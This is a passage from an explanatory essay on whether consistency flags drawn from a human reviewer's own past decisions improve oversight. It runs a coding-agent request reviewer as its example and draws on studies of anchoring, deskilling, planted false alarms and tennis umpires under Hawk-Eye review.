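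Zhang and Davis compared their tool with a traditional one in a study where every participant used both. They also ran two case studies, in which people ranked short films and graded open-ended course projects. The results suggest the tool can help people rank more consistently and with more confidence. Some differences between the tools were statistically significant, but Zhang and Davis don't treat them as conclusive because the sample was small.

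The finding about consistency is also limited evidence of better judgment. A tool that displays every conflict and lets the user edit either side should make rankings and criteria agree more closely, even if the judgments don't improve. For example, the festival judge could add a criterion called "overall quality", score the films in the order of the existing ranking and give it all the weight. This would remove every conflict without changing the ranking. The same problem would arise if the coding company measured its assistant by how closely the reviewer's final decisions matched the policy model, because she would get an excellent score by accepting every flag, right or wrong.

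The tool also helps users rank items. An AI system or a mathematical procedure can suggest where each item belongs, and the user checks every placement. These suggestions could have influenced the rankings in a way that pointing out conflicts would not. The AI features were switched off in the grading study because of privacy rules, which makes it the cleaner example of help with inconsistency. But it was a case study, so it can't show that the grades were better.

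### When flags affect unflagged decisions

The obvious way to test the assistant is to switch flags on for a random half of the reviewer's requests and compare the results with those from the other half. This is cheap and produces thousands of comparisons from one person. Researchers used a similar design in Dane County, Wisconsin, to test risk scores for decisions about releasing defendants before trial. The one judge who took part saw the scores only for defendants with even case numbers.

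Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, explain that this comparison can fail because it assumes that showing the score in one case doesn't affect the judge's decision in another, which statisticians call non-interference. But judges try to treat cases alike. A judge who sees scores in only half the cases might ignore them all to be consistent, or might learn what tends to produce a high score and apply this to the cases without scores. Either way, the two halves no longer show what would happen with and without the scores.

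Raji and Liu model three ways the experiment itself could affect a judge's willingness to follow an algorithm. In their treatment exposure model, willingness grows with the share of cases where the judge has seen the algorithm's advice. In one version, the judge starts following the advice once that share passes a threshold. If the threshold is 60% and the trial shows advice in half the cases, the judge ignores all of it and the trial finds no effect. If the court later shows advice in every case, the judge follows all of it.

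The capacity constraint model works in the opposite direction, because the judge can respond to only so many warnings. Suppose a judge starts out following 90% of warnings, and this falls by two percentage points for every 1% of cases that carry a warning. If 20% of cases deserve a warning but the judge sees only half of those warnings during the trial, the judge follows 70% of the ones shown. When the court shows them all, the judge follows 50%, so each warning does less good than it did in the trial. In the third model, trust falls as the judge sees the algorithm make more mistakes, so a trial of a poor early version could make the judge distrust an improved one.

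These models concern how people respond to the advice they see. Flags may have an even more important effect on decisions that carry no flag. If one flag reminds the reviewer that shared passwords matter, she will probably look for them in the next request too, even if flags are switched off for it. Alternatively, she may read less carefully because she expects the assistant to catch her mistakes.

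Here is how much this could distort a trial. Without the assistant, the reviewer makes lapses in 4% of her decisions. During the trial, flags lead her to correct 40% of the lapses in the half where they are switched on:

| What the flags do to her habits | Lapses left, flags off | Lapses left, flags on | Apparent effect | True effect, compared with 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She reads more carefully | 2.5% | 1.5% | 1 point fewer | 2.5 points fewer |
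| She reads less carefully | 7% | 4.2% | 2.8 points fewer | 0.2 points more |

In the first row, the assistant eliminates most of her lapses. In the second, it does slight harm, but the trial makes it look nearly three times as good as in the first. Collecting more decisions wouldn't help, because the error comes from the comparison itself.

*(De)Noise* mostly avoids this problem because each person reviewed estimates in only one way. Zhang and Davis's study is more vulnerable to it because people could apply what they learned about their own criteria with one tool when they used the other. Switching the coding assistant on and off in alternate weeks would have the same weakness, since habits formed in weeks with flags could persist into weeks without them.

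A company should test the effect of flags by giving them to some reviewers and not to others. Raji and Liu also describe a two-level design that economists use, in which different groups receive the treatment at different rates. For example, some reviewers could see no flags, some half of them and others all of them. Comparing the unflagged decisions across groups would show whether flags change reviewers' general habits as well as individual rulings.

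This takes many more reviewers. Suppose the company has 20, whose lapse rates average 4%, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. If it splits them at random into two groups of ten, the groups' averages will typically differ by about 0.9 points before anyone sees a flag, even if every reviewer makes thousands of decisions. Flags that halved the lapse rate would produce a difference of only about 2 points, which the trial could easily miss. The company can improve its chances of detecting the effect by measuring everyone's lapse rate for a few weeks beforehand and comparing how much each group changes.

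## Does a flag avoid the anchoring that recommendations cause?

The reviewer commits to a risk score before a flag appears, so the flag can't anchor that first score. But her final score is the one that counts, and it can still be anchored. On request 171, she settles on it after seeing four old requests that she scored between 6 and 8. How strongly this affects her depends on what the flag reveals and on why people move towards a number they have seen.

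### Anchoring and deferring

*Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?* (Collins, 2025) describes a demonstration of anchoring that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported in 1974. They spun a wheel numbered from 0 to 100, which they had rigged to stop at 10 or 65. They asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below that number, and then asked them to estimate the percentage. People who saw 10 estimated 25%, and people who saw 65 estimated 45%, even though the wheel had nothing to do with the question.

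The usual explanation of anchoring is that people start from the number they have seen, adjust away from it and stop once they reach a plausible answer. In *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020), Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues applied this to AI advice. Participants had between 10 and 25 seconds to predict whether a student would pass a class while shown an AI's prediction. On some trials, the researchers had deliberately reversed the AI's prediction. Participants given 25 seconds rejected these false predictions more often, as expected if adjusting takes effort, although Collins notes that the result was barely significant.

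Collins also objects to calling this anchoring. The experimenters told participants that the AI was 85% accurate and chose training examples to match that figure, but its accuracy in the test was only 58%. Participants had a good reason to follow the AI if they believed the experimenters. Following it for that reason is deferring, which means relying on a source because you think it is reliable, whereas people who anchor on a number from a wheel don't think the wheel is reliable.

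Deference and anchoring call for different remedies. Learning that half the flags are false should lead a reviewer to follow fewer of them, but it may not prevent anchoring, because a number can influence her judgment even when she knows it is worthless.

Moving towards advice can also be right. Suppose the reviewer scores a request 2, a colleague independently scores it 7, and both are prone to random errors of the same size. The best estimate is 4.5, so moving there would show no bias. In most experiments the machine's answer is both a possible anchor and real evidence, so it is hard to say how much of the movement is anchoring. These experiments can still show whether it matters if people judge before or after seeing the advice.

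### Deciding before seeing the advice

Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, had 1,156 people estimate how likely defendants were to break the terms of their pretrial release, and 732 people estimate how likely borrowers were to default. Each participant judged 40 cases. Some saw an algorithm's risk score along with the case. Others made a prediction first, then saw the score and predicted again. These are the average results, on a scale where 1 is perfect:

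| | Defendants | Borrowers |
|---|---|---|
| People without the algorithm | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| People who saw its score with the case | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| People who decided first: before seeing the score | 0.772 | 0.799 |
| People who decided first: after seeing the score | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| The algorithm alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

Green and Chen tried five ways of presenting the algorithm. In both tasks, final predictions were best when participants made their own prediction before seeing the algorithm's. The advantage was small and may have little to do with anchoring. The algorithm was more accurate than the participants, and the groups that matched its score more often tended to do better, so deciding first may have helped people use the advice rather than resist it.

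The third row is surprising. These people hadn't yet seen the score for the case in front of them, but they already did much better than people without the algorithm, apparently because they had learned from its scores on earlier cases. About 70% of their total improvement on defendants, and 75% on borrowers, was there before the advice appeared. The reviewer's first score on request 171 is therefore free of the flag on request 171, but not of the flags she saw last week. (Over months this could also affect her skill.)

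Deciding first also seemed to make the algorithm's influence more even-handed. When its score was higher than people's own estimates, it raised their estimates for Black defendants more than for white ones. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the algorithm and 1 means adopting its score, this racial gap was 0.38 when people saw the score with the case and 0.07 when they decided first. The two figures aren't fully comparable because Green and Chen measured the first against other people's unaided predictions and the second against each person's own first prediction, which earlier scores may already have influenced.

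In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested how people respond when advice is wrong. They asked 199 people to look at pictures of meals and pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, with help from a simulated AI that was wrong a quarter of the time. Some saw the AI's answer immediately. Others used one of three designs meant to make them think: they chose an answer before seeing the AI's, waited 30 seconds for it, or had to click to see it. The researchers pooled the three designs and found no significant differences between them, so the results aren't specific to choosing an answer first.

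When the AI was wrong, people followed it 64% of the time if they saw its answer immediately and 48% of the time with the three other designs. Their accuracy on these questions was 8% and 27% respectively, compared with 49% for people who had no AI, so the designs helped but wrong advice still did a lot of harm. Accuracy over all the questions was almost identical, at 56% with immediate answers and 57% with the other designs. This implies that the three designs lowered accuracy when the AI was right, from about 72% to 67%. Collins sees the same pattern in the student experiment, where everything that made people reject more bad advice also made them reject more good advice.

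### Experts who stick to their first answer

The participants in these experiments were laypeople recruited online. By contrast, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested 19 veterinary radiologists, who each checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's marks together with the X-ray. The other eight made a provisional diagnosis before seeing the AI's marks and could then revise it.

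When the AI marked a finding as present, radiologists agreed 71% of the time if they saw the mark before deciding and 65% of the time if they decided first. If order made no difference, a gap at least this large would still appear about 7% of the time, so the evidence is suggestive at best. The gap came mostly from findings that weren't critical to the animal's health, where the agreement rates were 76% and 65%. On critical findings, the gap was only two percentage points. The coding reviewer may likewise be easier to sway on a routine clean-up script than on a request that obviously matters.

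The radiologists who decided first rarely changed their minds, revising 70 of 10,560 judgments. Those 70 were about 5% of the cases where they and the AI disagreed. Based on the published figures, they had found about 61% of the AI's marked findings on their own, and seeing the marks afterward raised this by four percentage points. For the radiologists who saw the marks first, the increase was ten points, assuming the two groups were otherwise alike.

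This stubbornness had a drawback, because the AI was right more often than the radiologists (94% of the time, against 90% for those who decided first). But it helped when the AI was wrong. On findings where experts seldom disagree, the radiologists who decided first were right in 66% of those cases, compared with 62% for the others. When the AI was right, they were right slightly less often, 94% against 96%.

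This result is mixed for the assistant. The coding reviewer's own first answer also anchors her, and a flag has to overcome that. If she changed her mind as rarely as these radiologists did, the assistant would be harmless but almost useless.

Collins argues that people ignore good advice more often than they follow bad advice. AI systems usually outperform people on statistical tasks, so people also lose more by ignoring good advice than by following bad advice. Evidence from courts supports this argument. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on algorithmic risk scores, concludes that the scores have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions and that judges often override them.

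But the argument is weaker for a policy model. A model of an expert's own judgments is only slightly more accurate than she is on average, so she loses little by resisting it, except on the few requests where she has lapsed.

Some recent work treats AI as a remedy for bias. The Behavioural Insights Team's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) gave 3,793 adults in the UK and the US four scenarios designed to trigger well-known biases, including anchoring. Some participants had no AI help, some saw a language model's advice automatically or after clicking, and some saw advice that encouraged them to reflect. AI could reduce bias, but its effect depended on the design and the bias involved.

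The coding reviewer could use this kind of help, because the agent making the request can also anchor her. If the agent labels its request "routine clean-up, low risk", she sees a judgment of the risk before she makes her own. A flag that prompts her to check the script again could counteract the label's influence.

An assistant can also vary its help from case to case. AlphaGalileo's *AI Recommendations* describes later work by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos on a system that learns when to give a full recommendation, when to give part of an explanation and when to withhold the answer. In two experiments with 316 and 964 people, participants who used a version trained for accuracy made better decisions than those who always received a recommendation with an explanation. This is evidence against showing a recommendation every time, but it doesn't isolate the effect of withholding the answer, because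 the system adapted to several things at once, including the person's skill.

### A second look at mammograms

The largest test of an aid that acts only after an expert has decided comes from German breast-cancer screening. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women at 12 screening sites. Two radiologists read each woman's scans independently, and each could choose to use AI software. At least one of them used it for 260,739 women.

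The radiologist first reads the scan without seeing where the AI suspects cancer. If the radiologist calls the scan unsuspicious but the AI rates it as highly suspicious, the software's "safety net" feature shows an alert and marks the suspicious region. The radiologist must then accept or reject the suggestion.

| Step | Examinations |
|---|---|
| The AI rated the scan as highly suspicious | 3,959 |
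| A radiologist had read it as unsuspicious, so the alert appeared | 2,233 |
| The radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 |
| The woman came back for more tests | 541 |
| Doctors diagnosed breast cancer | 204 |

About one alert in eleven led to a cancer diagnosis. That precision would be poor for most purposes, but missing a cancer does far more harm than taking a second look at a scan. The 204 cancers made up 12% of all those found in the AI group. Eisemann and colleagues write that radiologists would otherwise have missed them, though the second reader might have caught some. Of the 204, 61 were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that doesn't always progress, so some of those women may not have needed treatment. Learning how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were right will take years of follow-up.

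These radiologists changed their minds after 48% of alerts, far more often than the veterinary radiologists did. Alerts appeared in less than 1% of examinations, only when the AI's confidence was very high, and the software required a response to each one. The assistant's flags can share all these features, so the result is encouraging.

PRAIM doesn't show that waiting reduced anchoring, because no group saw the suspicious regions before reading the scans. The software also tagged 59% of the scans in the AI group as "normal", and radiologists could see these tags in their worklist before reading. They typically spent 16 seconds on a tagged scan and 30 seconds on one without a tag or an alert. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it. This result reflects both the tags and the delayed alerts, and it depends on statistical corrections because the radiologists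 chose when to use the software.

The biggest difference from the assistant is that the safety net compares a scan with a model of disease and doesn't use the radiologist's own past readings. Its makers trained that model on more than two million images with labels from sources such as biopsies. If a radiologist always overlooked a certain kind of tumour, the safety net could raise an alert every time, whereas a policy model of that radiologist would predict the oversight and raise no alert.

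### What a flag gives away

This would do no harm if she reread the script every time, but the flag lets her skip that step. At the strict threshold, she gets about eight flags a day, and half of them point to a lapse. If she switched her answer each time, she would fix four lapses and reverse four sound decisions. She may also find it easier to switch from "allow" to "escalate" than the other way, because a needless escalation takes the security team ten minutes, while allowing a dangerous script after a flag leaves a record that she ignored a warning. So flags on "allow" could make her more cautious in general, whether or not they are right.

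A flag on the risk score can reveal less about the model's prediction. Suppose the assistant flags any score at least three points away from the prediction, without giving a direction. If the reviewer entered a 5, the prediction could be anywhere from 0 to 2 or from 8 to 10. She wouldn't know whether to go up or down without looking at the script again.

But she entered a 2, and no score on the scale is three points lower, so the prediction must lie between 5 and 10. If she guesses the middle of that range, 7.5, she is close to the model's 7. A flag that omits the direction hides it only for scores from 3 to 7. If she usually escalates requests she scores at 5 or more, a flag on a 2 also reveals the predicted ruling.

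The old requests can give away even more than the flag. Here is what she could work out from different messages about request 171:

| After she enters a 2, the assistant shows | What she can infer about the prediction |
|---|---|
| "Escalate, risk 7" | It is exactly 7 |
| A flag and four old requests with their scores | It is probably between 6 and 8 |
| A flag without a direction | It is between 5 and 10 |
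| A flag and four old requests without their scores | It is between 5 and 10, plus whatever she remembers of the old scores |
| Later, request 171 beside one old request, with no flag or scores | One of the two scores may be out of line |

The running example uses the design in the second row. Hiding the old scores would be a simple improvement, since the overseer could still see that all four scripts used a password to the customer database. She needs that fact, and it doesn't commit her to any particular score.

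The method in the last row reveals the least. The assistant shows her request 171 next to an old request at the end of the day and asks her to score both again. She can't tell from the screen which score looked odd, or by how much. She might raise the score for request 171, lower the old one or repeat both. In the apartment-pricing experiment *(De)Noise*, which used pairs in a similar way, telling people that a pair was inconsistent had no significant additional effect. The company would therefore probably lose little by leaving out the notice.

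However, the clean-up script has already run by then, so pairs suit only decisions the company can reverse. She may also notice that the pairs always include a request she scored too low. Mixing in some random pairs would make this pattern harder to exploit.

Hiding information to reduce anchoring can leave an overseer with a misleading set of examples. Telling her that she escalated 12 of the 20 most similar requests prevents this, but it also gives her the predicted answer and its probability. A company that cares most about independent second judgments could show her the examples first and the count only after she has confirmed or changed her decision.

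### The reviewer's own past as an anchor

If the reviewer sees her old scores, both the 2 she has just entered and the 7 or so she gave to similar requests influence her second judgment. She might compromise on 4 or 5.

A compromise is sensible when both numbers contain random error, as with the two colleagues. But request 171 deserves about a 7 if the password opens the customer database and a 2 if the security team replaced the password that morning, so a compromise would be wrong either way. The reviewer can find out which is true. The company can therefore look for compromises in its log. If her revised scores are often halfway between her first score and the old ones, she may be averaging them instead of rereading the scripts.

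A reviewer's past decisions influence her even when no assistant shows them to her. Echterhoff, Yarmand and McAuley (2022), in *AI-Moderated Decision-Making*, studied 117 academics who judged applications to a graduate programme one after another. They trained a statistical model to predict admission from 305 features of each applicant, without the order of the applications. The longer a reviewer had gone without accepting anyone, the less clearly the model supported her decision. The pattern was similar when online participants judged product reviews.

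Echterhoff and colleagues call this anchoring on one's own recent decisions. They suggest that after many weak applicants, an average one looks good and gets in. This is the opposite of the wheel's effect, because the earlier cases push the next judgment away from them. The admissions pattern alone doesn't prove that order causes it. Strict reviewers, for example, have longer runs of rejections and may also make decisions that are harder to predict.

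Echterhoff and colleagues' experiment with product reviews is better evidence because it changed the order in which people saw the items. An algorithm estimated how strongly a person's earlier decisions were affecting them and chose the next item to reduce the effect. Agreement with the correct answers rose by 7%, and the correlation between successive decisions fell by 0.07. They also tried correcting decisions afterwards, with gains of 2% on admissions and 5% on product reviews. As they state it, the correction rule can turn a rejection into an acceptance but not the reverse, so its gains can't come from undoing overly generous acceptances, which is the mistake they describe.

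A flag could catch some of these mistakes. If the reviewer has just escalated ten alarming requests, request 171 may look tame and get a 2. A policy model that doesn't take the previous rulings as input will still predict a 7. The designer should therefore leave the previous few rulings out of the model's features, for the same reason that the hour of the day should be left out.

The assistant should also choose the old requests under the flag from different days and different points in the queue, which makes them a better guide to her usual standard. If all four come from one alarming afternoon, their scores may share the same distortion.

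### Planting false alarms

A company can measure how readily its reviewers follow warnings by planting false ones. *Build AI Systems for Discernment, Not Approval* (Lee, 2026), a talk by a Duolingo engineer, describes such a test. People take Duolingo's English exam at home, and human proctors later check the recordings along with any alerts from AI software. Some alerts flag copy-typing, where a test-taker appears to be typing out a text instead of composing an answer.

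The researchers attached fabricated copy-typing alerts to specific moments in old recordings of honest test-takers, then mixed the recordings into the proctors' ordinary work. The proctors regularly scored above 90% on accuracy checks but accepted half of the fabricated alerts.

The researchers then changed the proctors' instructions without changing the software. The new guidelines described an alert as preliminary and required proctors to find independent evidence in the video before upholding it. The estimated rejection rate for fabricated alerts rose from 50% to 71%. Rejections of genuine alerts also rose, from 9% to 13%. The researchers tested the two sets of instructions one after the other, not on randomly assigned groups, so something else may have contributed to the change.

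We can apply these rates to the coding reviewer's flags. The loose threshold flags about six lapses and 19 sound decisions a day, and the strict one flags about four of each:

| Threshold and guidelines | Lapses fixed | Sound decisions spoiled | Net gain per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose, original guidelines | 5.5 | 9.5 | −4.0 |
| Loose, revised guidelines | 5.2 | 5.5 | −0.3 |
| Strict, original guidelines | 3.6 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
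| Strict, revised guidelines | 3.5 | 1.2 | 2.3 |

If the reviewer followed false flags as often as the proctors did, the loose threshold would do more harm than good even with the better guidelines, but the strict one would still help. The coding company could adopt a similar rule: the reviewer changes a decision only if she can name something in the request that justifies the change, such as the password on line 40.

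The proctors' rates may be too pessimistic for flags. The proctors saw the alert before forming a view, while the coding reviewer has already made a decision and, like the veterinary radiologists, may be reluctant to change it. But a flag draws on her own record, which she might trust more than an outside detector. Rare flags could also be more persuasive, since people in an earlier experiment followed advice more often when they received less of it. Nobody in these experiments received a false flag about their own past decisions, so the company would have to measure the rate itself.

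The company could use repeat cases to test safely whether flags sway a reviewer, because her answers to them have no practical effect. Suppose she sees an old request again and gives the same ruling as before. The assistant flags the ruling anyway and shows her four requests that really are similar, with their rulings and scores hidden. If she reverses 20% of these rulings, but only 3% when she takes a second look without a flag, the flag accounts for the other 17 points. The company should tell her beforehand that some flags are tests. She will then probably check all flags more carefully, so the company would have to keep planting test flags for the measured rate to remain accurate.

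## Does the reviewer's judgment stay independent over time?

A reviewer who decides before any flag appears has formed her own view of the request. Over months, independence also means that she can still judge requests without the assistant, and that she disagrees with colleagues only for her own reasons. An aid can protect one of these aspects of independence while damaging another. For example, a shared recommender might leave a reviewer's skill intact but make her scores conform to everyone else's.

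A reviewer can even lose the habit of forming her own view. If she trusts the assistant, she could click "allow" on every request and read only the ones it flags. If she would normally escalate 44 of her 200 daily requests (22%) and the assistant can flag at most ten a day, she would allow at least 34 of those 44 without reading them. She might not notice this unless somebody checked her unflagged decisions.

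### Colonoscopy with and without AI

The best-known evidence of skill loss under AI aid comes from colonoscopy, where software marks suspected polyps on the screen while the doctor examines the bowel. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021 and then had it on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

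Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies in the earlier period and 22.4% of 648 in the later one. That is a drop of 6 percentage points, with a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience.

With the software on, the same doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations. That was about 3 points higher than in unaided examinations from the same months, so the software seems to help. But it was about 3 points lower than in the months before the software arrived, although that difference wasn't statistically significant after adjusting for differences between patients. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some randomised trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI because the doctors doing the unaided examinations had also been using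 AI for other examinations.

The software may not have caused the drop. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, argued that the heavier workload could have lowered detection. Osmani also doubted that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that they might only have changed their habits.

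The patients differed too. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they didn't know why more than a third of the examinations were done. The two centres with the highest detection rates at the start fell the most, as we would expect if those rates had been high partly by luck. Doctors also found the same number of advanced adenomas per examination in both periods, so any extra growths they missed were probably less dangerous. The Polish researchers told critics, including van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses and not to settle the question.

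*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence of skill loss after exposure to medical AI. A later trial in Norway found no loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. These are the shares of examinations in which they found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

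| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's rate changed significantly between the first phase and the last. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI by then, while the Polish doctors still used it on other days. The loss might therefore disappear once doctors stop using AI.

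But *Reply to Henry and East* describes a study in which doctors also alternated between examinations with and without AI, and their unaided detection held up over three years, so alternating evidently doesn't always do harm. Neither result rules out a loss of skill, because improvement with practice over such long periods could hide it. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it. They may have paid it little attention and so had little chance to become dependent on it.

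One study with serious weaknesses found a loss, and two later studies found none. Van de Sande and colleagues offer an interpretation that fits Osmani's doubt. They suggest that when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and turn their attention elsewhere. They consider this harmless as long as people can still do the work when the tool fails, so they recommend regular periods with the AI off and separate records of how well doctors perform with and without it.

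### Would a flag do less harm?

There is good reason to expect the coding reviewer's judgment to stay independent, because the assistant shows her nothing while she reads a script. She has to do the whole search herself, 200 times a day. Colonoscopy software, by contrast, marks the screen during the search, so a doctor can start waiting for marks instead of looking for polyps. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less when they used such software.

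Knowing that a flag might follow could still make the reviewer careless. Budzyń and colleagues also cite an experiment with mammograms in which readers' detection fell when they expected AI support. If the expectation alone lowers detection, it helps less to show the flag only after she has made her judgment.

Nobody appears to have tested whether months of flags preserve a reviewer's skill or erode it. The company could test this by running the assistant silently for a while before the reviewer sees any flags, then keeping one day a week free of flags. On the silent days, the assistant would only count the decisions it would have flagged. Suppose the count rises from eight a day in the first period to ten a day later. Over ten days in each period, the totals would be 80 and 100, and chance alone typically produces a difference of about 13. Over forty days in each period, the totals would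 be 320 and 400, with a typical chance difference of about 27, which is much stronger evidence of a real change. At one flag-free day a week, though, forty days take most of a year. Somebody would also have to read the decisions, since a change in the reviewer's standard would raise the count too.

### Five reviewers and one recommender

Some companies have several people judge the same case and use the average, because their mistakes partly cancel out. How much they cancel depends on how far the mistakes are correlated, meaning how far people tend to be wrong in the same direction on the same case. If n reviewers are equally accurate, then

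spread of the average = spread of one reviewer × √((1 + (n − 1) × correlation) / n)

Suppose five reviewers score a request from 0 to 100, and each reviewer's errors have a standard deviation of 10. If the errors correlate at 0.2, the standard deviation of the average is 10 × √(1.8/5) = 6.0. If they correlate at 0.6, it is 10 × √(3.4/5) = 8.2, which loses most of the benefit of asking five people. At a correlation of 0.6, even an unlimited number of reviewers would do no better than two whose errors correlate at 0.2.

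A shared recommender raises the correlation between reviewers' errors because every reviewer moves towards the same number and takes on part of its error. But it may also make each reviewer more accurate, which the figure of 8.2 does not account for. If the recommender's errors also have a spread of 10 and are unrelated to the reviewers' errors, and each reviewer moves halfway from her own score to the recommendation, the correlation rises from 0.2 to 0.6, while the spread of each reviewer's errors falls from 10 to 7.1.

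Personal policy models work differently. Suppose each reviewer's spread of 10 combines a lasting bias of 8 with occasion noise of 6 (the squares add up, 64 + 36 = 100). Flags based on her own past can reduce the noise but leave the bias alone. If they halved the noise, which is optimistic, the results would compare like this:

| | Spread of one reviewer | Correlation | Spread of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
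| No aid | 10 | 0.2 | 6.0 |
| Everyone moves halfway to one recommendation | 7.1 | 0.6 | 5.8 |
| Personal flags halve each reviewer's noise | 8.5 | 0.27 | 5.5 |
| The company adds the recommendation as a sixth opinion | 10 | 0.2 | 5.3 |

The recommender improves individual reviewers' judgments the most but barely improves their average. Reviewers move halfway toward its recommendation, which gives it half the weight in the average, when about a quarter would be best. The company benefits more from the same recommendation by hiding it from the reviewers and averaging it with their judgments afterwards.

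The danger is greater where the recommender is weak. Suppose its spread is 15 on a new kind of script, and the reviewers still move halfway toward its recommendations. Each reviewer's spread falls from 10 to 9.0, so a company that checked its reviewers one at a time would conclude that the recommender was helping. But the spread of their average rises from 6.0 to 8.1.

### When differences are a defect

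In the running example, only one person judges each request, so there is no averaging across reviewers. If one reviewer usually allows a certain kind of script and another usually escalates it, the outcome depends on who is on duty. This is a nuisance for the agent's owner, but it is an injustice to a defendant whose freedom depends on which magistrate hears the case. The Texas magistrates often disagreed about similar defendants.

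Personal flags can make reviewers disagree more often. Suppose one reviewer allows 90% of these scripts and another allows 10%, with their exceptions falling at random. If both judged the same script, they would disagree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If flags then led each to follow her usual practice more closely, so that one allowed 98% and the other allowed 2%, each would be more consistent with herself, but they would disagree 96% of the time. Disagreement rises because they make fewer of the random exceptions that sometimes led them to the same decision.

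It makes sense for a company to preserve disagreement between reviewers when they may know different things, or when reasonable people differ on the question and the company wants both views. When similar cases should be treated alike, the company needs a common rule, which flags based on each reviewer's own past judgments can't supply. The flags can make the need for a rule easier to see, though, because a disagreement between two reviewers is easier to spot when each is consistent.

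### Tennis umpires under review

A reviewer who knows she is being checked may decide differently even when no flag appears. Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024), in *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, studied this in professional men's tennis, where officials rule whether a ball landed in or out. From 2006, players could challenge a call, and the Hawk-Eye camera system then showed on a large screen where the ball had landed. The officials made their call before seeing the system's answer, just as a reviewer decides before seeing a flag.

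Hawk-Eye was already recording the ball at some tournaments before players could challenge calls, so the researchers could use its data to check officials' first calls in both 109 matches without review and 589 matches with review. Without review, officials wrongly called "in" about 25% of balls that landed up to 20 mm outside the line. With review, that rate rose by 8.6 percentage points, while the rate of wrong "out" calls on balls up to 20 mm inside the line fell by 4.1 points.

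Almog and colleagues think officials were avoiding wrong "out" calls because they are more awkward to correct. A wrong "in" call is usually simple to put right, because the ball was out and the point is over. An "out" call stops play, so if Hawk-Eye shows the ball was in, the chair umpire has to decide whether to award the point or replay it, and players can dispute that decision. In matches with review, challenges corrected 34% of the wrong "in" calls within 100 mm of the line and only 22% of the wrong "out" calls, so officials don't seem to have been avoiding the mistake that players were most likely to expose.

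Officials showed no sign of taking less care because the system would catch their mistakes. Their overall error rate within 100 mm of the line was 1.1 percentage points lower with review, a difference that could be due to chance. This result is more encouraging for flags than the mammogram experiment, but officials risked being shown wrong in front of a full stadium, and a private flag carries no such penalty.

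The tournaments with and without review weren't the same, and the researchers couldn't identify individual officials. When they looked only at tournaments that appeared in both periods, their measure of the shift between the two errors shrank from 14.5 to 10.2 points and was no longer statistically significant. But comparisons within matches support their reading. Officials called more close balls in for the rest of the match after Hawk-Eye overturned an "out" call, and fewer after it overturned an "in" call, though the second response was weaker. According to Almog and colleagues, two 2026 studies of baseball's new challenge system also found that umpires adjust their calls under review.

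For the coding reviewer, "escalate" resembles an "out" call because it stops the agent's work. If her ruling goes to the security team immediately and a flag then makes her withdraw it, she has to explain herself to colleagues. She can change "allow" to "escalate" without anyone noticing. Over time she might learn to allow the close calls, which is the more dangerous habit. (A record of warnings she had ignored on allowed requests could push her the other way.)

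Such a shift can cancel the benefit of review. Almog and colleagues compared the value of Hawk-Eye with and without the change in officials' behaviour. They found that the change made review more valuable if both kinds of mistake were equally bad, but less valuable once a wrong "in" call was more than about four times as bad as a wrong "out" call. In the earlier coding company example, wrongly allowing a script that opens the customer database loses 100 hours, while a needless escalation takes ten minutes, a ratio of 600 to 1. The company should therefore show the flag before either ruling leaves the reviewer's screen, so that both are equally easy to change, and watch whether she starts to escalate fewer close calls.

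Hawk-Eye also differs from the assistant because an official avoids being overturned by getting the call right, while the reviewer avoids flags by doing what she usually does. If she starts asking herself "what do I normally say to this?" before she has understood the script, her first answer is no longer independent, even though it comes before the flag. Fitting the policy model to her first answers wouldn't remove this influence, because earlier flags would already have shaped them.

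### Selective judges and self-image

A reviewer can also protect her independence by ignoring the aid, and judges often do. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that there is little evidence on when overriding an algorithm makes a judge's decision better or worse. The judge may have noticed something missing from the data, such as remorse, or may be reacting to something irrelevant, such as the defendant's manner.

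Chen is concerned that overriding an algorithm can increase disparities between defendants, as it did in Alex Albright's Kentucky bail study, where judges followed the algorithm selectively.

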